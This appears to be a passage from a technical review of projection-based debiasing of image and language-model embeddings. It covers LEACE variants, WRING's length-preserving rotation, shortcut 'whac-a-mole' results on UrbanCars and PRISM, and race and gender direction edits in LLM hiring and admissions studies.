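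SPLINCE differed from LEACE by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers, as the retraining theorem suggests. Another published method, which uses each image's attribute label to subtract the overall difference between groups, did worse than leaving the original embeddings unchanged. It raised a nonlinear classifier's within-diagnosis AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142.

The study's weak point is its rarest group, since only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung. TC-LEACE therefore had to estimate one of its two directions from about 100 examples in 768 dimensions. This probably explains why a linear classifier did slightly better on new images after TC-LEACE than after LEACE.

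### Eighty-five pairs of face attributes

To see how the loss depends on the correlation, He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In each pair, one attribute served as the task and the other as the property to hide. The absolute value of β ranged from 0 to 0.684, with the strongest correlation between smiling and high cheekbones. They used embeddings from four image encoders, including CLIP.

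After LEACE, classifiers given the task label could still predict the hidden attribute with an average AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder, which preserved 91 to 97 percent of the original advantage over chance. This reflects nonlinear leakage more than the conflict between the two targets, because for CLIP, a linear classifier given the task label reached an AUROC of only 0.579, rising to 0.619 for the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

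The damage to the task also depended on the correlation. He and colleagues derive a formula for it, which assumes that a classifier's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in every group. If the two task classes are Δ standard deviations apart within each attribute group, then after an overall deletion the AUROC for comparing a male doctor with a female nurse is

Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. Comparing a female doctor with a male nurse gives the same formula with 1 + β. Suppose the AUROC was 0.9 for every kind of pair. With β = 0.6, it falls to 0.70 for male doctors and female nurses, and rises to 0.98 for the reverse. The first kind makes up 64 percent of all comparisons between a doctor and a nurse in the example and the second only 4 percent, so the overall AUROC falls to about 0.77.

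This formula estimates the damage before anything is removed. Across the 85 pairs, it predicted the loss from comparisons between attribute groups with an average error of about 0.003. That loss averaged 0.011 to 0.014 for linear classifiers, and 0.031 to 0.039 for the most strongly correlated third of the pairs.

TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss in the most strongly correlated third of pairs, made almost no difference in the middle third, and did very slightly worse in the weakest third, where it removes an extra direction for no benefit. He and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that it would reduce the loss across all pairs. The average loss fell for all four encoders, but the result wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE is worth the extra labels it needs mainly when task and attribute are strongly correlated, and the formula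 can indicate in advance how large the loss would be.

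## Does removing one bias strengthen others?

Projecting out gender can also change how strongly an embedding is associated with race, age or any other attribute nobody meant to edit. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) argue in *WRING Out the Bias* that this usually makes the other biases worse, because projection shortens vectors and cosine similarity divides by length.

### A shorter vector has larger cosines

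Let d be a direction of length 1 that is perpendicular to the bias subspace. The projection doesn't change the embedding's dot product with d, so Px·d = x·d. But the cosine divides this by the length of Px, which is smaller than the length of x:

cos(Px, d) = (x·d) / ‖Px‖ = (‖x‖ / ‖Px‖) cos(x, d)

The embedding's cosine with every direction perpendicular to the bias subspace therefore grows by the same factor, the ratio of the embedding's old length to its new one. Gerych and colleagues define an embedding's bias between two groups as the difference between its cosines with the group directions d₁ and d₂. If both directions are perpendicular to the bias subspace, this difference grows by the same factor.

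In the worked example from the start, removing u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from x = (2, 1, 2) cut its length from 3 to √5. The directions (0, 0, 1) and (0.8, −0.6, 0) are both perpendicular to u, so the projection left the dot products of x with them unchanged at 2 and 1. The bias between them, measured as the difference in their cosine similarity to x, therefore grew from (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, to (2 − 1)/√5, or 0.45, an increase by a factor of 1.34.

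The factor grows with the share of the embedding that lay inside the bias subspace. It equals 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine between the embedding and the part that the projection removes. In the example c is 0.67, which is very high. At c = 0.5 the factor is 1.15, and at c = 0.2 it is 1.02. This amplification always happens, but it is small unless the projection removes a large part of the embedding.

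### When the subspaces overlap

If d₁ and d₂ are not perpendicular to the bias subspace, the projection also changes their dot products with the embedding. Write r = x − Px for the removed part. For directions of length 1, the new bias is

(‖x‖ / ‖Px‖) × old bias − r·(d₁ − d₂) / ‖Px‖

The subtracted term is zero when the subspaces are perpendicular. Otherwise, it can shift the bias in either direction, depending on which of the two groups the removed part was more similar to.

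In the same example, r is (1.2, 1.6, 0). The embedding x is equally similar to (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), so it has no bias between them. After the projection, it has a bias of 0.54, because r contributed to x's similarity with (1, 0, 0) but not with (0, 0, 1). Between (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), the bias falls from 0.33 to −0.09.

Gerych and colleagues expect most pairs of concepts to be close to perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space are. For gender and race in photographs of faces, they report an average cosine of at most 0.026 between the directions. But even this small overlap can change a bias more than amplification does. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has a cosine of 0.2 with the gender direction and a race bias of 0.05, and the gender direction's dot product with d₁ − d₂ is 0.026. Amplification adds about 0.001 to the race bias, while the overlap shifts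 it up or down by about 0.005. The effect of a projection on other biases is therefore hard to predict, and the projection won't always increase them.

### Which systems the rescaling affects

The amplification factor changes results only in systems that compare cosines across vectors of different lengths, or against a fixed standard.

If a picture library edits the query and ranks its photographs by cosine, dividing by the edited query's shorter length raises all the scores by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But a library that returns every photograph with a cosine above 0.3 would return more of them.

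If the library edits the photographs' embeddings too, each photograph's remaining similarities are scaled by a different factor. They rise by 15 percent for a photograph whose cosine with the removed direction is 0.5, but by only half a percent for one whose cosine is 0.1. Photographs with stronger gender cues therefore move up the ranking, whichever gender they show. Editing the embeddings of the sentences that stand for categories has a similar effect, since the category whose sentence embedding loses the most length gets the largest increase.

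A fixed linear score w·x + b involves no division by length. If w is perpendicular to the bias subspace, the projection doesn't change the score. For example, the third coordinate of x is 2 before and after the projection. If w isn't perpendicular, the score changes by w·r. But many networks rescale their internal vectors between layers, and the factor applies again wherever they do.

### WRING keeps the length

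WRING (weighted rotational debiasing) puts back a vector as long as the one it removes. Its formula is

x′ = Px + ‖r‖w

where w is a direction inside the bias subspace that is equally similar to every group. Since Px and w are perpendicular, x′ has the same length as x, and its cosine with any direction perpendicular to the subspace stays the same. The embedding also ends up equally close to all the groups, so the target bias is gone. If the columns of A are the group directions, scaled to length 1, then w points along A(AᵀA)⁻¹1, where 1 is a column of ones. With two groups this is simply the sum of the two directions.

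A toy example shows what happens to the vector's length. Let the three coordinates stand for gender, "person" and "doctor", and let the directions for photographs of men and women be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Both directions have a "person" component because both describe photographs of people. The table again starts from x = (2, 1, 2).

| Edit | Result | Cosine with "doctor" | Cosine with "person" |
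|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 2) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Project out both group directions | (0, 0, 2) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Project out only their difference | (0, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| WRING | (0, 2.24, 2) | 0.67 | 0.75 |

WRING moves all the length that gender had into "person", leaving "doctor" unchanged. This amplifies only the content that the groups share.

The table also shows that much of the difference between projection and WRING can come from the choice of subspace. Projecting out both group directions deletes "person" along with gender, a drawback of using whole embeddings instead of differences, as described earlier. Projecting out only their difference still makes the embedding equally similar to both groups but shortens it much less.

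WRING has a practical drawback as well. The length ‖r‖ is different for each input, so no single matrix can carry out the edit.

### What happened to the other biases

Gerych and colleagues ran searches on four datasets, each time removing one attribute from the query and measuring the bias in another. The attributes were gender and race for the face photographs in FairFace and CelebA, breed and background for the dog pictures in Spawrious, and season, colour and gender for a catalogue of fashion products. They searched the face photographs for words such as "attractive", "bossy" and "exotic", and the dog pictures for phrases such as "threatening a child".

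Bias here means the largest gap between a group's share of the top search results and its share of the collection. The paper's main charts show the absolute change in the other attribute's bias, so a reduction also counts as a failure. The next table shows the signed changes from the paper's appendix, for group directions taken from average image embeddings.

| CLIP model | Target bias, original | Target bias, projection | Target bias, WRING | Change in other bias, projection | Change in other bias, WRING |
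|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, OpenAI | 0.167 | 0.048 | 0.048 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| Small, OpenAI | 0.135 | 0.047 | 0.045 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| Large, trained on LAION | 0.145 | 0.040 | 0.044 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

Both methods removed about the same amount of the target bias, but only projection substantially increased the other bias. The increases varied widely, with standard deviations of 16 to 21 points. When the bias directions came from text, projection changed the other bias by less than 1 percent, but it barely reduced the target bias in one model and increased it in the other two. SFID, which overwrites selected coordinates, had little effect on either bias.

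The side effect was very large in some searches. When Gerych and colleagues removed race from words about behaviour and searched CelebA with the large OpenAI model, the gender imbalance, originally 17.7 percentage points, changed by 20.5 points on average. A fall could not have exceeded 17.7 points, so most of this change must have been an increase. With WRING, the change was 0.5 points.

These results support WRING, but the amplification factor probably didn't cause them. The bias measure depends only on which photographs reach the top of the ranking, and a factor common to all photographs can't change which ones do. If the researchers edited only the queries, as their formulas describe, the changes must come from the overlap term.

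The overlap is also likely to be much larger than 0.026 for directions taken from images, and the small cosines probably describe the directions from text. The average embedding of photographs of men shares most of its content with the average for photographs of white people, so the two should be nearly parallel unless the researchers centred the embeddings first. Projecting out the averages for men and women therefore deletes a good deal that has nothing to do with gender, and WRING restores much of it. The comparisons don't include a projection that removes only the difference between the averages for men and women, which would show whether the rotation is needed.

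Gerych and colleagues replaced projection with WRING in a method like BendVLM, which builds new directions for each query. WRING again disturbed the other attribute less than projection did.

The accuracy results are less clear. In the fashion catalogue, removing colour from the LAION model lowered the accuracy of searches for tops from 0.81 to 0.63 with WRING and to 0.77 with projection. The standard deviations were around 0.1, and WRING did better than projection in other rows of the table, but the results don't support the paper's statement that WRING consistently maintains accuracy.

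The researchers also removed gender from CelebA and had CLIP classify hair colour. The table gives the accuracy gap between groups, in percentage points, for gender and for three attributes the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. The FairerCLIP method needs labels and training.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.02 | 1.57 | 5.30 | 5.04 |
| FairerCLIP | 11.71 | 13.49 | 12.75 | 13.47 |
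| Projection | 11.87 | 5.05 | 6.36 | 7.33 |
| WRING | 9.24 | 4.07 | 8.88 | 5.22 |

WRING reduced the gender gap most. It raised worst-group accuracy for gender from 72.8 to 80.6 percent, compared with 78.9 for projection and 84.8 for FairerCLIP. But WRING widened the skin tone gap from 5.30 to 8.88 points, while projection widened it to 6.36. Across the three other attributes, the gap grew by an average of 2.1 points with WRING and 2.3 with projection. On this task, the two methods had almost the same side effects, which were far smaller than FairerCLIP's.

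### When a classifier has two shortcuts

Removing one bias can also strengthen another in a classifier trained afterwards. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named the problem after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures built to study this problem. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. In the training data, 95 percent of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95 percent have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. A model can use either cue as a shortcut, and both point to the wrong class in only ten pictures per class,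 or 0.25 percent.

An ordinary image classifier reached 97.6 percent accuracy on pictures with the same mixture. Its accuracy was 15 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues then tried methods that use labels for one shortcut to reduce reliance on it. These worked, but they made the classifier rely more on the other shortcut. In the worst case, balancing the training pictures by object alone increased the accuracy drop caused by a misleading background from 15 to 60 points.

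None of these methods was a projection, so their results show only that a trained classifier can behave this way. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out when it should happen in a simplified linear model. Each feature adds to the score if it points to the right class and subtracts if it points to the wrong one. Suppose the car is worth 1.5, the background 1 and the object 2. When only the object misleads, the score is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so the classifier is right. Removing the background leaves 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the classifier is wrong. The object still counts for 2, so the error comes from losing the background's contribution rather than from greater dependence on the object.

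When both cues mislead, the score rises from −1.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can harm some groups. The proof covers training on pictures edited so that the shortcut no longer matches the class, but deleting the shortcut's coordinate and refitting the classifier gives the same scores in this model.

Experiments with real bird photographs fit the theory. Alavi added two shortcuts to the photographs, a background and a watermark, and trained on pictures with swapped backgrounds. Accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark fell from 97.3 to 93.5 percent, while worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 to 93.4 percent. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 percent. The harm to individual groups can be much larger. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four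 lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

### Projection on UrbanCars

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested projection and related methods on UrbanCars. They embedded the pictures with CLIP, edited the embeddings, and trained a linear classifier on the result.

Three of the methods they compared use a language model to name the shortcuts. In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model with the class names to list attributes that are likely to occur with each class by coincidence. They offer two ways to remove those attributes. PRISM-mini embeds the attributes' names as text and projects out all the resulting vectors, using the same formula as Chuang and colleagues. PRISM has the language model write scene descriptions that combine each class with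 each attribute, and trains a matrix on their embeddings. The training pulls together descriptions of the same class in different scenes and pushes apart descriptions of different classes in the same scene. Of the two, only PRISM-mini is an orthogonal projection in the sense used here. The third method, RoboShot, prompts a language model for features that help or harm the recognition of a class and uses them to build projections.

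Mertia and colleagues also gave PRISM and PRISM-mini the true shortcuts instead of the language model's guesses. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column is worst-group accuracy when both cues mislead.

| Edit | Overall | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.9 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| RoboShot | 72.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 8.1 |
| PRISM | 61.5 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
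| PRISM, true shortcuts named | 67.9 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 17.7 |
| PRISM-mini | 73.8 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, true shortcuts named | 76.6 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 21.0 |

Every edit made the classifier worse than it was on untouched embeddings, partly because the language model predicted the shortcuts poorly. A language model can predict that pickup trucks often appear on country roads, but not that a cow will be beside the truck, because Li and colleagues pasted the cow in. Naming the true shortcuts helped, but the classifier still fell short of the 38.7 percent it scored on untouched embeddings.

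Mertia and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to overlap between the text directions for the two shortcuts, which have a cosine of 0.58. Removing one direction takes away 34 percent of the other's squared length (0.58² ≈ 0.34), and the classifier can then use what remains. They regard this as another case of whac-a-mole.

That explanation works for removing one shortcut, but PRISM-mini removed both when the researchers named both. Its formula corrects for overlap between the two text directions, so nothing remains along either. In Alavi's model, cleanly deleting a shortcut can't lower worst-group accuracy. And if the classifier had only switched from relying on the background to relying on the object, accuracy would probably have improved somewhat when the background was misleading, but it fell in every column.

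A more likely cause is that the projection deleted information about the cars. The classes are called "urban" and "country", and the shortcuts are urban and rural things. The embedding of "city street" or "cow" therefore shares a good deal with the embedding of the class itself, and PRISM-mini deletes what they share. Mertia and colleagues also mention this possibility. Backgrounds may also vary along different directions in images than in text, in which case part of each shortcut survives the projection.

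Their results on datasets with a single shortcut, where the classifier has no second one to switch to, support the same conclusion. They tested PRISM-mini on birds with misleading backgrounds, actions in unusual places, and an age classification task with a demographic shortcut, the last two at several levels of bias. PRISM-mini lowered the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy in all seven settings, by 3 to 21 points.

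PRISM-mini didn't cause this harm when the researchers skipped the training and compared pictures with the class sentences by cosine similarity. It raised worst-group accuracy from 39.6 to 53.4 percent on the birds and from 0 to 6.5 percent on UrbanCars, and made little or no difference elsewhere. The class sentences can't adapt to the data, so removing a misleading direction can help. A classifier trained on labelled pictures can already give that direction less weight, and the projection also deletes other information the classifier needs.

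### Learning a map from confusable pairs

Mertia and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require anyone to name the shortcuts. It starts from the observation that two pictures from different classes with very similar embeddings usually share a shortcut. In the training data, 18.1 percent of all pairs of an urban and a country car share a background type, an object type or both, compared with 94.8 percent of the 986 most similar pairs.

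The method has four steps:

1. Collect the pairs from different classes whose cosine is above a threshold.
2. Collect pairs from the same class whose cosine is below another threshold.
3. Train a matrix W, starting from the identity, to push the first set of pairs apart and pull the second set together. A pair stops counting once its cosine passes a set margin.
4. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings Wx.

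W can stretch directions as well as shrink them, so it isn't a projection. The method also isn't strictly training-free. CLIP's weights stay fixed, but the method learns W's entries, about 590,000 of them, by gradient descent, and every training picture needs a class label. Someone must also choose two thresholds and two margins for each dataset using held-out data. Choosing them by worst-group accuracy requires shortcut labels for that data too.

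With W, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose to 81.18 percent and overall accuracy to 90.59 percent. The paper's main table also gives 81.18 percent as the overall accuracy of the untouched embeddings, which seems to be an error. The supplement gives 83.87 percent instead, and only that figure fits the paper's statement that the untouched embeddings' overall and worst-group accuracies are 45.16 points apart.

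The reported percentages fit a test set of 496 pictures, with 62 in each of eight groups. Exactly 416 correct answers out of 496 gives 83.87 percent, but no whole number of correct answers gives 81.18 percent. That figure could be a worst-group accuracy averaged over three runs. Runs with 50, 50 and 51 correct answers out of 62 would give both 81.18 percent and the reported standard deviation of 0.93.

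The result for the version that uses W with CLIP's class sentences is harder to trust. The main table lists the same worst-group accuracy for it, 81.18 percent with a standard deviation of 2.28, but a single run in the supplement reached only 66.13 percent.

### How far UrbanCars generalises

The test set is small. In the worst group, the original embeddings gave 24 correct answers out of 62, PRISM-mini gave 7, and PRISM-mini with the true shortcuts gave 13. The drop to 7 is too large to be chance. The drop to 13 probably is too, but its size is uncertain.

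The problem also depends heavily on the image encoder. Mertia and colleagues repeated the test with DINOv3, a newer encoder trained without text. A linear classifier on its unmodified embeddings reached 80.6 percent accuracy in the worst group, about the same as CLIP with the learned matrix. Adding the matrix to DINOv3 raised this only to 83.9 percent. For someone who can choose the encoder, that choice may matter more than the debiasing method.

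The shortcuts in UrbanCars are unusually strong and independent of each other. Li and colleagues studied three shortcuts that arose naturally in ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs: texture, background and watermarks. Methods for reducing shortcuts still tended to increase reliance on at least one of them, but by a factor of 1.31 at most and usually by less than 1.1, compared with up to 3.9 on UrbanCars. The researchers retrained only the last layer on ImageNet, but only one method did so on UrbanCars, and it increased reliance by a factor of just 1.2. Projection doesn't change the encoder either, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to its effect.

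Shortcuts like the pasted cow also occur in real datasets. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the factories that sell them, and that classifiers had learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a carton. CLIP had learned this too, and adding a similar watermark to the test pictures raised its accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points. A language model given only the word "carton" would probably not name this shortcut.

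## Does projection make decisions such as hiring fairer?

A language model that screens job applications reads a whole CV and answers yes or no without passing a finished embedding to a separate classifier, so the projection has to happen inside the model. In the most successful test so far, this approach cut the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates from as much as 12 percentage points to 2 or less. In a test on smaller models, a related edit removed only part of the bias and sometimes made the model reject every candidate.

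### Projecting inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps an embedding for each. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, partly from the embeddings of earlier tokens, and adds it to that token's embedding. After the final layer, the model predicts the next word from the last token's embedding. If the prompt asks for a yes-or-no decision, the predicted word is the model's decision.

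An edit can therefore apply to one token or all tokens, at one layer or every layer. Researchers usually estimate separate directions for each layer.

Later layers can undo a projection applied at a single point. Suppose the name "Tamika" gives its token a race component of 2, and someone deletes the race direction from the last token at layer 10. The name's token is unchanged, so if layer 11 copies half of its race component to the last token, the last token has a race component of 1. Editing all the tokens at layer 10 prevents this, but a later layer can still infer race from other details, such as the applicant's college, and write it along the same direction. Editing all the tokens at every layer deletes each new component as it appears, but doesn't remove race information that lies along other directions.

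More edits also increase the risk of damaging the model. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLINCE to several layers of Llama 2, the results became erratic.

### Zero or the midpoint

Ordinary projection sets the component along the bias direction to zero, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Suppose the embeddings of CVs with names typical of white people average 12 along the race direction, and those with names typical of Black people average 8. Only the difference of 4 reflects race, but projection also removes the midpoint of 10, which is part of the input that later layers were trained on.

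The alternative is to move every embedding to the midpoint, b = 10, much as the SPD method for vision-language models adds an average back after projecting:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the embedding and u is the bias direction, scaled to length 1. Setting b = 0 gives ordinary projection, but any fixed b makes the groups indistinguishable along u. In the example, projection moves the average embedding by 10 units, while resetting to the midpoint moves each group's average by 2.

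In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) report that in early trials, zeroing the race and gender directions worked for two models but left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect this is because Gemma-3's embeddings are unusually long. Resetting to the midpoint worked for all the models.

### Early tests on bias benchmarks

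Before anyone tested projection on hiring decisions, researchers mostly tested it on benchmarks of stereotyped language. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared five debiasing methods on four models of that period. Two of the methods, SentenceDebias (from Liang and colleagues) and iterative nullspace projection (INLP), use projection. For both, Meade and colleagues estimated the subspaces from the last layer's output, averaged over the tokens in each sentence.

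They used three bias benchmarks. SEAT gives an effect size like the one Liang and colleagues reported, where 0 means no measured bias. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure how often a model rates a stereotyped sentence as more likely than one that contradicts the stereotype, and 50 percent means no tendency either way. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The table shows the results for gender.

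| Model and edit | SEAT | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 4.5 |
| BERT, SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 4.5 |
| BERT, INLP | 0.204 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.113 | 62.7 | 56.9 | 30.2 |
| GPT-2, SentenceDebias | 0.251 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 65.5 |
| GPT-2, INLP | 0.119 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 42.5 |

Both projections improved BERT's scores, but the benchmarks gave conflicting results for GPT-2. SentenceDebias gave it the best StereoSet score and the worst SEAT score. It also more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity, which casts doubt on the StereoSet result. Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would score a perfect 50 percent, so an edit can improve the score just by making the model worse at language.

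Projection worked less well for race and religion. INLP raised BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for race from 62.3 to 68.0 percent. SentenceDebias lowered GPT-2's score for religion from 62.9 to 35.2 percent, a slightly larger bias in the opposite direction, though the religion test has only 105 examples.

The most consistent method in the survey was Self-Debias, which isn't a projection. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt makes more likely.

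Meade and colleagues caution that these benchmarks can reveal bias but can't show that a model is free of it. They also note that they didn't study harm to people in real use. Good scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat job applicants.

### CVs with realistic job descriptions

Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions directly, using 111 real CVs from information technology workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, then used a model to decide whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

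With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work. The race gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, was under 2 points in each of the four open models. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's careers page. The average gap rose to 11.6 points in Mistral Small 24B, and it reached 14.9 points with one of the instructions. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average gaps between 6 and 9 points.

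These gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the smaller gender gaps mostly favoured women. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Asking the commercial models for a brief explanation before the answer removed most of the bias, but the bias returned when the prompt also said that only the top 10 percent of candidates should get an interview. The explanations never mentioned race or gender. In one case, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker. It called the government experience transferable for Williams but counted it against Baker.

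### The effect of resetting race and gender

Karvonen and Marks found one bias direction for race and one for gender at each layer, using short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023. They averaged the embeddings of all tokens for each group and subtracted one group's average from the other's. They divided each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. When the model read a CV, they reset the embeddings' components along both directions to their midpoints at every token and layer.

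Dividing by the standard deviations reduced the damage to Gemma-3, but the deleted direction then isn't exactly the difference between the group averages. In the earlier example with a mean difference of (1, 1) and variances of 1 and 4, this edit would leave 32 percent of the difference's length. The edit therefore doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, and its success depends on whether later layers use what remains.

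The next table shows the results with Meta's company description. Each gap is the average absolute difference between the groups across the four instructions, in percentage points, ignoring which group was ahead. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, scored in percent.

| Model | Race gap, before | Race gap, after | Gender gap, before | Gender gap, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
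|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 75.7 | 75.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 73.2 | 69.5 |

The race gap fell by at least three quarters in every model. The gender gap fell less, and in Gemma-3 12B it hardly changed. Under one instruction, that model still favoured women by 5.4 points after the edit. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias is always below 2.5 percent, but they average over the four instructions, which lets gaps in opposite directions cancel. Each gap is based on only about 220 pairs of decisions, so one point is roughly two candidates, and some of the remaining gaps may be noise.

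The directions also worked in other settings. When the prompt included a description of General Motors and an instruction to be highly selective, the edit reduced average race gaps of 2.5 to 5.8 points to below 1 point. In another test, the CVs had no names and signalled race only through membership of the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The edit reduced the largest average gap from 7.6 points to about 2. The scenarios used to find the directions signalled race in other ways, which suggests that the models represent race along much the same direction whether they infer it from a college or a name.

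The edit also changed how many people got interviews. Gemma-3 12B accepted 48 percent of white candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates before the edit, and 67 percent of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain Gemma's increase, because both groups ended up above Black candidates' original 59 percent. Mistral's acceptance rate stayed at around 33 percent for white candidates and fell from 46 percent to about the same level for Black candidates. An employer would need to check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

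### Race subspaces in smaller models

Two months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) reported less encouraging results in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on short invented profiles of university and job applicants. A university profile gave the applicant's name, average grade, number of student clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. Each name suggested that the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or white.

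Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with white names and 50 percent of those with Black names. Instructions not to discriminate made the decisions worse. One raised Gemma's bias in admissions by 45 percent, others made it reject every applicant, and several made Llama accept nearly everyone.

To find where the models represented race, the researchers used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a subspace from the model's decisions:

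1. Take two profiles with different names and qualifications, and run the model on both.
2. At one layer, replace the part of the first profile's embedding that lies inside a candidate subspace with the same part of the second profile's embedding.
3. Let the model finish, and compare its answer with the one it gives when the first profile simply has the second profile's name.
4. Adjust the subspace to make the two answers match as often as possible, over about 2,000 pairs.

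In symbols, if the columns of U span the subspace, step 2 replaces the first embedding x with

(I − UUᵀ)x + UUᵀy

where y is the second profile's embedding. The best results came from the last token, a little over halfway through Gemma's layers and near the end of Llama's. There the answers matched in up to 85 percent of cases for Gemma and a little over 70 percent for Llama, where chance is about 50. The subspaces were very large, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072.

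The researchers then tried two edits at that token and layer. Averaging replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with its average over all races, and projection deletes it. To compute their bias score, they take the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions that each profile receives, one for each race, then average it over profiles and multiply by 100. The score is 0 if race never changes a decision. Before the edits, Gemma scored 13.5 in admissions, which means that the decision varied with race for 27 to 31 percent of profiles. The changes in acceptance are in percentage points.

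| Model and task | Bias, original | Bias, averaging | Bias, projection | Acceptance, averaging | Acceptance, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.5 | 5.8 | 2.6 | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.6 | 5.3 | 0.0 | +2.3 | −64.4 |
| Llama, admissions | 14.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | +1.1 | −12.7 |
| Llama, hiring | 26.8 | 37.8 | 0.0 | −12.5 | −69.4 |

Projection worked best for Gemma in admissions, but in hiring both models rejected every applicant after projection. Rejecting everyone gives a perfect bias score but makes the system useless. Deleting 500 random dimensions from Gemma had the same effect, so the failure may come from deleting a quarter of the embedding, regardless of what that quarter contained.

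Averaging was safer for Gemma, but it reversed the bias in Llama's hiring decisions. Llama's hiring rate fell from 83 to 20 percent for Asian applicants and rose from 50 to 85 percent for white applicants.

The subspaces also transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan tested Gemma's admissions subspace in three new settings. In hiring, averaging reduced the bias from 7.3 to 2.7 and raised acceptance by 4 points. They count this as a success, but deleting a random subspace at the same layer did almost as well, with a bias of 4.0 and a 6-point rise in acceptance. When the prompt presented the same facts as a bulleted list, averaging cut acceptance from about 41 percent to 4 percent. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging reduced the bias from 22.3 to 4.8, but replacing the whole embedding with an average did equally well. In Llama, no subspace transferred successfully.

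### Why the results differ

Karvonen and Marks deleted one direction per attribute and found that the effect carried over to new prompts, but when Nguyen and Tan deleted hundreds of directions, the effect mostly didn't carry over. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results, and no experiment has tested these differences separately.

How the directions were found probably matters a lot. A difference between group averages depends on how the embeddings vary with race across many scenarios, while distributed alignment search rewards any subspace that produces the right answer to one kind of prompt. By the last token, the model has partly computed its decision, so a 500-dimensional subspace can easily include directions that encode the yes or no itself. Those directions could change with the wording of the prompt even if the representation of race did not.

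Nguyen and Tan also edited only the last token at one layer. The name's token kept its race component, which the several remaining layers of Gemma could have copied back to the last token. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, which prevents this copying. Neither study measured how much race information the later layers contained after the edit, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

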